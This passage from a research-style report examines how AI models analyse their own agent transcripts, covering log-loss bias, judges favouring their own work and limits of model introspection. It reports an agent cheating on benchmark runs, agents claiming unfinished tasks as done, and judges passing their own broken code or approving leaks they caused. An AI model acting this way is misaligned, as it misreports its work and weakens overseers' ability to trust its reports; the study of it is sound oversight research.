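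OpenAI warned that its six reports describe individual cases and do not establish how common such behaviour is. The cases still show why researchers should inspect the finished files when they can, rather than rely on the agent's own report that it completed the task.

### Which runs reach the analyst

Even a complete transcript doesn't help if nobody retrieves it. Records of runs are lost when a machine crashes, a retention period ends or a user deletes a conversation. A keyword search then misses others, as OpenAI's first selection did in the Hugging Face investigation. Outsiders usually have access to even less. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that existing incident reporting relies largely on public data, which excludes sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought or browser history.

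The analysis can also lose transcripts because the analyst model refuses to read them. Developers train models to refuse requests for help with things like break-ins or dangerous chemistry, and a transcript about either may resemble such a request. If the analysis program silently drops every refused transcript, it will tend to drop the ones that matter most. Researchers can avoid this by labelling refusals separately and passing those transcripts to a person or another model.

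Cut-offs also affect which cases are counted. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which three reviewer models look for cheating and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI counted a case if the average rating was at least 5. Ratings of 10, 2 and 2 average 4.7, so that case is left out despite one reviewer's maximum rating. A lower cut-off would include it but also let in more false alarms, so readers need to know the cut-off to interpret a published count.

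After researchers have found the troublesome runs, they still have to decide what to do with them. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. METR tried to measure Sol's time horizon, but Sol cheated in some of the runs, and METR said the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated those runs. The Decoder reports a range of 11 to 270 hours, depending on how METR counts the cheating. The highest figure is almost 25 times the lowest, and very few errors in reading a transcript could change a result that much.

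### When failures leave fewer logs

Logs often don't go missing at random, which makes their loss more harmful. A hard task is more likely to crash the machine, exhaust the budget or fill the context, any of which can leave its log missing, and it is also more likely to fail.

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks and fails 200, a failure rate of 20%. Of the 800 successful runs, 95% leave a complete log, but only 60% of the failed ones do. The analyst receives only the complete logs, 760 from successes and 120 from failures. It labels every one correctly but still reports a failure rate of 120 out of 880, or 13.6%. If only 30% of the failed runs left a complete log, the reported rate would be 7.3%.

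The general rule is simplest in odds, meaning failures divided by successes:

observed odds = true odds × (share of failures logged ÷ share of successes logged)

Here the true odds are 200 to 800, or 0.25. Multiplying by 0.60/0.95 gives about 0.158, which corresponds to a rate of 13.6% instead of the true 20%. The two shares affect the result only through their ratio, so a study that loses half of its logs at random still gets the right rate on average. This example has a large error even though it keeps nearly 90% of the logs, and collecting more logs of the same kind would not correct it.

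This bias can also reverse a comparison. Suppose the company improves both the agent and its logging. The new version fails 16% of the time, and 95% of both its successful and its failed runs leave a complete log, so its measured failure rate is also 16%. The old version's measured rate was 13.6%, so the agent appears to have got worse when it has become more reliable. The bias can also make the measured failure rate too high, for instance if engineers save failed runs for debugging and let the successful ones expire.

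The researcher can put bounds on the error by counting how many runs started. In the first example, 120 of the 1,000 have no complete log. If all of those had succeeded, the failure rate would be 12%, and if all had failed, it would be 24%. That range is wide, but it contains the true figure. To narrow it, the researcher could pick 30 of the missing runs at random and inspect the files they left behind. About 20 of the 30 should have failed, which implies 80 failures among the 120 and brings the estimate back to 20%.

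Filling in the missing runs from the agent's own status reports would take less work. If the agent had reported success for all of them, the estimate would drop to 12%, further from the truth than if the researcher had ignored those runs.

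## How a model judges its own work

Even after the missing runs are recovered, someone still has to judge whether each one failed. A model may overrate its own work when judging it, a tendency that researchers call self-preference. Self-attribution bias is a separate effect that depends on whether the conversation presents the work as the judge's own. Researchers have measured both, mostly on short answers and small pieces of code rather than on long agent runs.

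### How a judge reaches a verdict

A judge model usually works in one of three formats. In pairwise comparison, it receives a question and two answers and names the better one. In direct scoring, it reads one answer and gives it a number. In rubric-based evaluation, it reads one answer and a criterion, such as "the reply contains no commas", and returns "met" or "not met". Most self-analysis of transcripts resembles the rubric format because the model answers yes-or-no questions such as "Was the task completed?"

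In a pairwise comparison, the verdict can be a single token, "A" or "B". The model assigns each possible token a probability before producing one, and researchers often record these probabilities to see how close the decision was. They also present each pair twice with the order swapped, since many judges favour the answer in a particular position. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested three commercial models as judges, and each gave a different verdict after the swap in more than 45% of cases.

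### What a ten-point gap shows

Suppose a judge compares its own answers with another model's on 100 questions and picks its own in 70. That alone doesn't show bias, because its answers may really be better in 70 cases, or in 80. In a real example from Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama-3.1-70B, while Llama gave Qwen's answers 50.0%. Qwen's win rate according to the reference labels was 54.5%, so it had, if anything, underrated its own answers.

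Now suppose that independent labels favour the first judge's answers in 60 of the 100 pairs. If the labels are right, the judge has credited itself with ten more wins than it earned. But two very different judges could produce that gap:

| | Careful judge | Erratic judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Picks its own answer when it is better (60 pairs) | 60 | 45 |
| Picks its own answer when it is worse (40 pairs) | 10 | 25 |
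| Total picks of its own answer | 70 | 70 |
| Wrong verdicts | 10 | 40 |

The gap is the net result of errors in both directions, so a researcher can't use it to work out how many individual verdicts are wrong. For the erratic judge, the gap itself is uncertain, because the judge made 25 errors in its own favour and 15 against, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time.

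The gap also doesn't show what caused it. The judge may favour long answers and happen to write long ones, or it may be guessing on the questions it finds hard. The reference labels may also be wrong, for instance if they come from models that underrate the judge's style.

### Three measures

The ten-point gap is what Chen and colleagues call the DBG score, for the difference between a biased judge and a "gold" one:

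DBG score = judge's win rate for its own answers − reference win rate for the same answers

The DBG score is based on a simple model of judgement. An unbiased judge picks its own answer with probability σ(δ), where δ is the difference in quality between its answer and the other one, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. A biased judge picks its own answer with probability σ(δ + b), and the DBG score is the average of this second probability minus the first. The model assumes that the judge perceives quality correctly and then adds a bias, b. A judge that picks at random violates this assumption. It doesn't favour its own answers, but it picks them 50% of the time. If they deserve to win only 10% of the time, its DBG score is 40 points.

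Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) instead adapted the equal-opportunity difference from research on fair decision-making, where it can compare how often a bank approves creditworthy applicants from two groups:

equal-opportunity difference = P(judge picks the better answer, when it is the judge's own) − P(judge picks the better answer, when it is another model's)

The coin-tosser scores zero on this measure, as it should. The careful judge in the table scores 25 points, because it picks its own better answers every time and the other model's better answers in 30 of 40 cases. The erratic judge scores 37.5 points, although both judges have the same DBG score. One remaining weakness is that the two halves of the formula cover different questions. The second half covers the questions that the judge answered worse than the other model, and those may be harder for it to judge.

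For rubrics, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use a ratio:

self-preference ratio = share of the judge's own failures that it passes ÷ average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

A ratio of 1 means that the judge is as lenient towards itself as towards other models. The denominator excludes other models from the judge's family, so that favouritism towards the whole family does not hide the judge's favouritism towards itself. The ratio does not measure the size of the problem, because a judge that passes 2% of its own failures and 1% of other models' has the same ratio as one that passes 80% and 40%.

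### What the measurements found

Chen and colleagues tested open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on 500 examples each of general requests, German–English translation, and questions that tend to attract false answers. Three other models supplied the reference labels by majority vote. When the researchers paired Qwen models of different sizes with Llama-3.1-70B, the smallest Qwen model, with 0.5 billion parameters, had a DBG score of 41.7 points, while the 14-billion-parameter model had a score of 2.1. They concluded that larger models are fairer judges. However, a small model that guesses would produce the same pattern, because it would choose its own answer half the time even though few of its answers are better than the much larger model's.

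Small DBG scores are also hard to interpret because the reference labels are imperfect. In a check on 100 requests, human raters agreed with the reference on 74% of the pairs. Two judges with the same overall win rates would agree on about 54% by chance. Labels of this quality can reveal a 40-point bias but can't reliably reveal a 2-point bias.

Pombal and colleagues avoided this problem in part of their study by using criteria that a program can check. One test, LiveCodeBench, has models write code. The researchers took 177 problems with 5,685 individual tests and asked each judge whether a given program would pass a given test. These are the results for five of the twelve judges:

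| Judge | Own failures it passed | Unrelated models' failures it passed | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge overall, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but also the most lopsided. Its own code failed 337 tests, and it marked 128 of those as passed. If it never marked a passed test as failed, it would estimate its own failure rate at 3.7% instead of the true 5.9%. For a self-analysis, this underestimate matters more than the ratio. Llama 4 Maverick has a modest ratio but would miss more than three-quarters of its own failures.

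The effect was much weaker on IFEval, which checks simple instructions such as avoiding commas. Eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, but the researchers count only two as statistically significant. GPT-5 had only 32 failures there, too few to support a firm conclusion. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of about 4.6 points out of 100, and the small Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly 11. The two Llama models were stricter with their own answers than with other models' answers. The reference for HealthBench was a majority vote of five models, one from each family studied. When the researchers removed the judge's own family from the vote, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67, so the original figure was probably too low.

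A judge can favour related models' work as strongly as its own. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-oss-120B had a ratio of 6.0 for its own failures and 9.0 for those of GPT-5, the other OpenAI model in the study. A developer therefore can't assume that using another of its models as the judge solves the problem.

### Favouritism or a hard question?

A model that answers a question wrongly may also struggle to tell right answers to that question from wrong ones. As a judge, it may then pick its own wrong answer even if it has no bias towards its own work. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) designed a check for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*.

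They take a question on which the judge's answer lost to a rival's, according to the reference. They then find another model whose answer to the same question also lost to that rival's, and have the judge compare this stand-in with the rival's answer. The question is as hard as before, but neither answer is now the judge's own. If several stand-ins are available, they use the average. The measure is a difference in probabilities:

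excess self-preference = P(judge votes for its own losing answer) − P(judge votes for another model's losing answer)

For example, when Llama-3.3-70B had answered a question in the general-knowledge test MMLU incorrectly, it still gave its own answer 65.4% of the vote on average, compared with about 42% for the stand-ins. The 23.3-point difference might be favouritism, but the other 42 or so points would have occurred without it.

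Roytburg and colleagues applied this to reproductions of four earlier studies, totalling 37,448 comparisons. They report that the quality of the judge accounts for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. The excess was still statistically significant in 28 of the 54 combinations of judge and task in their main table, and was zero or negative in 21.

The average overstates how completely the effect disappears. It matches a simple mean of the percentage reductions in 50 of the 54 combinations, excluding the four for news summaries. Combinations in which a judge voted for its own answer less often than for the stand-ins raise the mean, because they count as reductions of more than 100%. In the 28 combinations where the effect remained, the reductions range from 47% to 97%.

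The check also changes which models look biased. Qwen2.5-0.5B, the small model with the DBG score of 41.7 points, gave its own inferior answers to general requests 49.8% of the vote and gave the stand-ins almost exactly the same share, so it was choosing almost at random. On MMLU, the excess rises steadily with size within the Qwen2.5 family, from 2.8 points for the 3-billion-parameter model to 19.3 points for the 72-billion one. This is compatible with the finding that larger models are fairer, because the two measures have different denominators. The DBG score averages over all pairs, and a large model has few losing answers to favour, while the excess covers only the losing answers.

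Some of the null results are weak evidence. On a set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B had an excess of 9.4 points, which narrowly missed significance with only 29 wrong answers. A stand-in answer that loses to the same rival as the judge's answer may still be better or worse than the judge's, especially where quality is a matter of taste. Using only stand-ins with the same wrong answer, or only those from models of similar ability, gave consistent but noisier results. Stand-ins are chosen by outcome, so some may come from the judge's own model family. Any preference for that family then cancels out, and the test understates it.

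The GPT-5 result on code holds under a similar control. Pombal and colleagues restricted the comparison to 221 tests that both GPT-5 and GPT-oss-120B had failed, and GPT-5 still passed its own failures about seven times as often as the other model's. But two programs can fail the same test for different reasons. GPT-5 may spot the other program's bug because it didn't make that mistake itself, and overlook its own bug because it still has the misunderstanding that caused it. That would be a repeated error rather than favouritism, and related models can share the same misunderstanding.

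Both studies therefore suggest that much of what researchers call self-preference comes from poor judgement of hard items, but that some capable models show a real excess beyond this. Neither study tested a model released after 2025. A model's verdicts can also be unusable when favouritism isn't the cause. Qwen2.5-3B shows almost no excess on MMLU, yet it gives its own wrong answers more than half of the vote. A researcher who wants to count that model's errors needs a more capable judge, because another model of the same ability would do no better.

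### Explanations for what remains

Self-recognition is the oldest proposed cause of self-preference. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that models could pick out their own news summaries, and that models that were better at this also favoured their own work more. Fine-tuning strengthened both tendencies. Later results are mixed. Pombal and colleagues asked nine open models whether they had written each output. On code, the ratio was 1.88 for the judge's own outputs that it recognised and 0.72 for those it did not. On IFEval, the two figures barely differed. Even on code, the causation could be reversed if a judge tends to claim authorship of programs that look correct to it.

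The news summaries are now doubtful evidence. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated that experiment, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave their own inferior summaries 47 to 50% of the vote, and gave other models' inferior summaries 18 to 23 percentage points more. The reference labels came from GPT-5, which has the same developer, but that does not obviously explain a preference for *other* models' work.

Familiarity would not require the judge to identify the author at all. Researchers measure it with perplexity, which expresses how well a model predicts a text:

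perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each token, given the tokens before it)

A perplexity of 1 means the model predicted every token with certainty, while 10 means it was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A model's own output usually has low perplexity for that model, and Wataoka and colleagues attributed self-preference to a general preference for such text. If this fully explained self-preference, a judge would treat its own work the same as others' work with equal perplexity. Pombal and colleagues compared outputs within the quarter that had the lowest perplexity for each judge. The ratio there was 0.94 on IFEval and 1.03 on HealthBench, but 1.48 on code. Low perplexity could therefore explain most of the effect on IFEval and HealthBench, but apparently not on code. The other quarters contained too few of the judges' own outputs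 to test.

On code, the ratio rose with the length of the judges' outputs, from 0.90 for the shortest quarter to 5.32 for the longest. On HealthBench it rose only from 0.96 to 1.10, and on IFEval it showed no trend. Longer programs are harder to check, so the rise on code may be another form of the difficulty problem. Pombal and colleagues also grouped the code by how often all twelve judges had judged it correctly. GPT-5's ratio was about 9, 14, 15, 7 and zero, from the hardest group in which it had failures to the easiest. This suggests that difficulty affects its self-preference but doesn't fully explain it.

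### When the work is already in the conversation

These studies all vary whose work the judge sees, whereas *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) keeps the work the same and varies how it is presented. In the baseline, a user message in a fresh context gives the judge a piece of code or a proposed action to rate. In the "previous turn" format, the same text appears as the model's own earlier turn, and the user then asks for a rating. In the "same turn" format, the model produces the work and rates it in one response.

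The last two formats attribute the work to the judge implicitly, through the conversation's structure. The researchers also tested explicit attribution, using a fresh prompt in which they named the judge or another model as the code's author, or left the author unspecified. These statements typically changed a model's average rating by no more than half a point out of ten. Implicit attribution shifted ratings far more when the model had actually written the work.

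The study covers ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In one task, the models wrote patches for real software problems and rated the patches' correctness, which the projects' own tests could check. In another, the researchers planted comments in the code that encouraged insecure practices and kept the patches that followed them. They then asked the models to rate the risk of a patch or decide whether to approve it. Other tasks involved phishing messages and an email assistant that could leak confidential documents.

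The measure for the correctness task is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one. It was 0.99 in a fresh context, so about one pair in 100 would be in the wrong order. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, AUROC fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn format and to 0.89, or about 11 wrong pairs in 100, in the same-turn format. Working and broken patches became harder to separate because the ratings of broken ones rose more. In one of the insecure-code settings, a model was five times as likely to approve a dangerous patch. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a real leak of documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context and at 0 after making the leak itself. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

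Ordinary tests would miss most of this, because developers usually evaluate a judge on a fixed set of good and bad examples written by people or other models. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the same two formats, AUROC stayed at 0.99. A developer relying on that figure would expect the judge to be just as reliable on its own patches, and might set an approval threshold that lets many more broken ones through. With some fixed texts, the test can even suggest the opposite problem. When the researchers presented ready-made essays to models as if the models had written them, seven of the ten rated the essays as *more* harmful than at baseline.

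These results measure a shift in ratings and don't show that a model intends to protect itself. Khullar and colleagues stress that the effect can resemble collusion between copies of a model even when the copies have no plan to collude. They used simple tasks and did not test long agent runs, or runs in which a summary has replaced the early part of the transcript.

Self-attribution is most likely to affect an agent's judgment when it grades its work at the end of its own run. A fresh instance that reads the transcript as a document is much closer to the baseline. GPT-5.6 Sol read the Hugging Face logs this way, so self-attribution probably contributed little to its mild accounts. But a program can recreate the previous-turn condition by accident if it loads the stored messages back into their original roles and adds a question at the end, even if the run finished weeks ago.

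### Attempts to reduce the bias

Hiding the author's name does little to reduce a model's bias towards its own work. Explicit labels barely changed the ratings in the study by Khullar and colleagues, so removing them can't change much either. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that Llama-3.1-8B favoured its own news summaries even when the prompt concealed who had written them. Moving the work into a fresh context is more effective because it removes the implicit attribution, but the judge still has difficulty with hard items.

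Paraphrase goes further by disguising the style. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same style, either "attractive" or humorous. In the attractive style, Llama-3.1-8B's DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points and Llama-3.1-70B's from 3.3 to 1.4. In the humorous style, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell only from 8.4 to 5.9. Some of the effect therefore seems to come from the content. Mahbub and Feng (2025) tested synonyms and paraphrase on reading-comprehension answers, but when Roytburg and colleagues applied their stand-in check to that task, two of the three judges showed no excess self-preference that a disguise could remove. Paraphrase also suits agent transcripts poorly, because changing a command or an error message would change the evidence.

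More reasoning hasn't consistently reduced models' bias toward their own work. When Pombal and colleagues set Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning effort to high on IFEval, its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, but its self-preference ratio also rose, from 0.98 to 1.63. A majority vote of five judges from different families worked better on code, cutting the ratio for GPT-5's work from 20.2 to 4.2. The remaining bias is still large, partly because the judges made some of the same errors.

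Barzdukas and colleagues tried to reduce a model's bias towards its own work by changing its activations, the numbers each layer produces as the model processes text. One method averages the activations from examples where Llama-3.1-8B judged fairly and subtracts the average from examples where it favoured itself. The result, called a steering vector, is added to the activations during later judgements. The other method learns a steering vector from a few examples by trial and adjustment. They tested both methods on Llama's and GPT-3.5's summaries of 1,000 news articles, and built each vector twice, once from prompts that showed who wrote the summaries and once from prompts that hid it.

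Three of the four vectors reversed 97% of the judge's undeserved votes for its own summaries. Adding a reminder about self-preference to the prompt reversed none, and fine-tuning reversed 49%. However, the vectors also reversed 47% to 93% of the judge's deserved votes for its own summaries and 20% to 83% of its correct votes for the rival. Much of the apparent correction came from making the judge vote against its own summaries regardless of their quality.

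The careful judge from the earlier table started with 10 wrong verdicts out of 100. At the rates Barzdukas and colleagues report, the least damaging vector would correct nearly all of those 10, but it would also make wrong about 28 of the 60 verdicts the judge had rightly given itself and 15 of the 30 it had rightly given the other model. The judge would end with about 43 wrong verdicts. Fine-tuning, which changed far fewer correct verdicts to wrong ones, would leave it with about 14, still more than the original 10.

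## How a model describes its own conduct and reasons

A test can show whether an agent's patch works, but not why the agent wrote it that way. An analyst might ask the model for its reasons. If the model could accurately report reasons that no outsider could find in the log, that would be a strong argument for self-analysis, perhaps strong enough to outweigh the model's leniency towards its own work. Researchers have found some signs that models can do this, but little that would help someone reading logs.

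### People explaining their own choices

Psychologists studied this problem in people before it arose in AI systems. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. No shopper mentioned position when asked for reasons, and nearly all denied that it had affected their choice when the researchers suggested it.

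In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words and then named products. Learning "ocean–moon", for example, made students more likely to name Tide as a detergent. Such pairs roughly doubled the frequency of the related answer. The students hardly ever mentioned the words, and instead explained that Tide was the best-known brand, that their mother used it or that they liked the box.

Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their choices by consulting shared ideas about what usually causes them. If so, outsiders should give the same explanations. In one study, women read a job applicant's file and rated her intelligence, likability and other qualities. The researchers varied details, such as whether she had spilled coffee at her interview, and compared the ratings to find each detail's real effect. The women's accounts of what had influenced them closely matched the guesses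 of people who were told the details but never read the file. Both groups were mostly wrong, except about the ratings of intelligence, where the shared ideas happened to be right.

Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people have private knowledge of what they are feeling or planning, but doubted that people can observe the process that leads to a judgement.

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller made the main criticism in 1978. The researchers learned the cause by comparing groups, but each participant saw only one version of the situation and so lacked the evidence needed to notice it. An average effect also doesn't show what caused a particular person's choice, and some shoppers who denied that position had influenced them were presumably right. Smith and Miller thought psychologists should ask when people have access to their reasons rather than whether they do.

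Language models have shown behaviour close to that in the stockings experiment. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which the correct answer always came first in the prompt's examples. The models learned to choose the first answer but gave other reasons for their choices. Later work on planted hints found similar omissions in chains of thought.

### Can a model predict itself better than another model can?

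Philosophers use "privileged access" for knowledge of one's own mind that others can't get by watching. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which a person can notice without observing their own behaviour. For models, researchers turn this into a prediction contest. They train model A and an equally capable model B on the same examples of A's behaviour, then have both predict what A will do in new cases:

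self-access advantage = accuracy of A predicting A − accuracy of B predicting A

If the result is zero, the test gives no sign that A knows more about itself than B could learn from the same evidence. B has to be at least as capable as A, because otherwise A might do better simply by being better at prediction in general.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known early test of whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They asked models to predict features of their answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model trained on the same facts about Llama, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. This advantage disappeared when the task involved long outputs or sycophancy,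 a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

Those exceptions matter for logs. A model can predict the second character of a short answer by working out the answer and reading off the character. This gives it an advantage over outsiders, but it is closer to redoing the work than to remembering how the work was done. A fresh instance can't redo a five-hour agent run this way before answering a question about it.

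The comparison is also a problem because Llama and GPT-4o come from different developers, so GPT-4o may simply be bad at imitating Llama. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) addressed this by including very similar models among the 21 open models they tested, such as copies of one model trained from different random starting points. They gave each model pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They measured its preference directly, as the difference between the log probabilities it assigned to the two sentences, and also by asking it questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?"

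If a model has privileged access to its own probabilities, its answers should track them better than they track those of a very similar model. Song and colleagues found no such advantage once they allowed for how similar the models were. The correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. A second experiment on predicting the next word gave the same result, including on random strings of words, where there was no correct answer for the models to agree on. The researchers acknowledge that larger or closed models might do better. The findings also may not extend to an agent's reasons for an action such as deleting a file, which are very unlike small differences in the probability of a sentence.

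In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to judge claims about their own behaviour and about each other's. Training improved the predictions considerably, but the model trained on the other's behaviour did as well as the model trained on its own. The training therefore gave each model useful knowledge about itself that another model could also acquire.

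*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports the opposite. The researchers measured how much a model's explanation of an answer helps predict its behaviour, then swapped in an explanation from another model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations helped more in every family tested, even when the outside explainer was stronger. Some of this advantage may come from the model's access to its reasoning text, although the Gemma 3 models, which don't write any, also had the advantage. But all the outside explainers came from other families, so a closely related model might have done just as well. Song and colleagues used near-twins to rule out that possibility.

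A model's reports about its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks each token, show that inference can easily be mistaken for introspection. A model can sometimes state its own temperature correctly after writing a sentence. However, according to *In-Context Neurofeedback*, a model asked to write a "crazy" sentence generally reports a high temperature whatever the real setting is. It infers the temperature from the style of the text, which any reader could also do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that models guess their own temperature no better than they guess other models'.

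The same problem affects tests that derive the right answer from a model's internal states. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined a study of conflicts between what a model remembers and a claim in its prompt, for example that the capital of France is Rome. The original researchers had calculated from the model's activations how strongly each belief dominated, and the model had to predict which of three bands a case fell into. Llama 3-70B predicted the band for the remembered fact correctly 46% of the time. A simple classifier that received only the two names, "France" and "Rome", was right 50% of the time. A model could therefore reach Llama's score without examining its internal states, although the comparison doesn't prove that Llama and the classifier used the same cue, because the classifier could learn from up to 450 examples and Llama from only 30.

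### Planted concepts

Anthropic tested whether a model notices when a concept is planted in its internal state. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes this work, which the company first released in 2025. For each of 50 words, Lindsey made a steering vector by taking the model's activations for a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average activations for other words. He then applied the vector while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought. Because he had planted the concept himself, he knew the right answer.

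Lindsey counts a model's report about its own state as introspective only if the report is accurate and depends internally on the state it describes. A report doesn't count if the model could have inferred the state from its own earlier output, so conclusions a model draws from reading its transcript are not introspection.

At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed a planted concept before writing the word for it, and then named it correctly, in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials with no planted concept, the released models never reported one. Opus 4.1's failures were sometimes strange. After Lindsey planted "ocean", it wrote: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

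Another of his experiments is closer to log analysis. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a reply where it made no sense, and the model described it as an accident. When he also added the concept of bread to the activations that preceded the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. This suggests that the model used its earlier internal states, and not only the visible text, to judge whether it had meant to write the word. It also shows that the model can be wrong when it relies on those states, since Lindsey had inserted the word in both cases.

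In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the detection test on two of the largest open models with 821 concepts. Depending on where they injected the concept, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 53.9% of its coherent answers and Llama 3.1 405B in up to 31.7%. The models named the right concept in at most 13.9% and 12.9%, respectively. Neither model reported an injection in the control trials, though there were only 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

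Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models could partly perceive the planted concept, their wrong guesses should have resembled it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then make up what it is, much like the people in Nisbett and Wilson's account. Even the detection is unreliable. At one of the better settings, Qwen also reported in 29% of cases that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered yes to the real question more often than to either of these.

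Singh and colleagues tested whether models can tell an internal change from a strange prompt. In some trials, they left the activations unchanged and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both passed the ordinary test, often classified these trials as injections. When the models could also answer that they had been manipulated through the prompt, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The models may therefore be reacting to anything odd. Singh and colleagues could not run this test on the Claude models that Lindsey used, so his result might still hold.

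Training can make detection much more reliable. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites a study in which fine-tuned models detected up to 95.5% of planted concepts and named 71.2%, including concepts absent from their training, with no false alarms. These models were trained to spot one kind of interference. Explaining why an agent ignored an instruction is a different skill, and an analyst would need separate evidence that the model has it.

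### How training shapes self-description

A model can describe itself accurately without examining itself. Lindsey's example is a model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" because it was trained to. Its training text also includes many people's explanations of their motives, as well as fiction and commentary about AI, so the model has plenty of material for a convincing account of its own motives.

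Developers then shape the account on purpose. In character training, they choose traits they want, such as curiosity or honesty, and train the model on replies that display them. If a system prompt also describes the assistant as careful with private data, the model may repeat this when a user asks, even if its logs show otherwise.

*The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a model's self-description comes from post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. The researchers gave 206 open models a 48-item questionnaire. One scale covers warmth, absorption and a sense of meaning, and the other covers distress, loss of control, personal flaws and ambitions that people might find alarming. For 67 models, the researchers could compare versions from before and after post-training.

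Scores on the warm scale, which runs from 0 to 1, rose in 62 of the 67 pairs, and the average change across all 67 was a rise of 0.20. Scores also rose on average for each of the eleven organisations that built the models. The average score for distress and flaws hardly changed, although individual scores moved a lot in both directions. One Qwen model's score fell from 0.47 to 0.08. Among post-trained models, larger ones tended to score lower on this scale, a pattern that was absent before post-training.

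A model with a low score can still produce such statements. In an earlier round with 41 assistants, the lowest-scoring quarter agreed with distress items at 0.19 when answering as themselves and at 0.47 when answering as a typical person. Plisiecki and colleagues compare this to people giving socially desirable answers, except that here the developer manages the impression.

Models can't follow a chat format before post-training, so the researchers had to give the two versions the questions in different formats, which is a flaw in the before-and-after comparison. The link with size was also an unplanned finding, and 23 models, mostly ones that refused many items, gave too few valid answers to score. Still, a log analyst has reason to worry about the second scale, because some of its items concern admitting flaws. A model that has learned not to attribute faults to itself in a questionnaire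 might also omit its faults when it explains its own errors, though the study didn't test this.

These answers also don't reliably describe what a model does. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports a mismatch between how models describe themselves and how they behave. Assigning a persona in the prompt changed the questionnaire answers in the intended direction but had little consistent effect on conduct. Plisiecki and colleagues cite a 2026 study of 25 models in which the scales of a questionnaire designed for language models also largely failed to predict how raters judged the models' open-ended behaviour. The mismatch may therefore not be due only to the first study's use of questionnaires written for people.

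The surrounding text can change a self-report even when the internal state stays the same. Konrad, in *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, altered the activations of three open models and asked them about the resulting emotion-like states. When the prompt contained example answers that belonged to a different alteration, the models' reports moved towards those examples. Telling the models which mechanism the question concerned reduced the effect. An analyst who includes sample explanations in a prompt could get explanations that resemble the samples for the same reason.

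### "I did this because"

Suppose a researcher gives the transcript to a fresh instance of the same model a week after the rainfall run and asks, "Why did you estimate the missing values?" The instance replies, "I did this because the analysis needed a complete series." It has no memory of the run, and it writes "I" because the researcher addressed it as "you" and because the transcript presents the agent as the same assistant.

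If the transcript includes the original chain of thought, the reply may be a fair summary of what the agent wrote at the time, but if only the agent's summary survives, with its two words "gaps filled", the reply is a guess any programmer could have made. Readers can't tell which it is from the wording. As a simple precaution, researchers can have the analyst model write "the agent" instead of "I" and cite the line that states the reason. If it can't find one, the researcher should record the explanation as a guess. Even a cited line shows only the reason the agent gave, since chains of thought can omit the real one.

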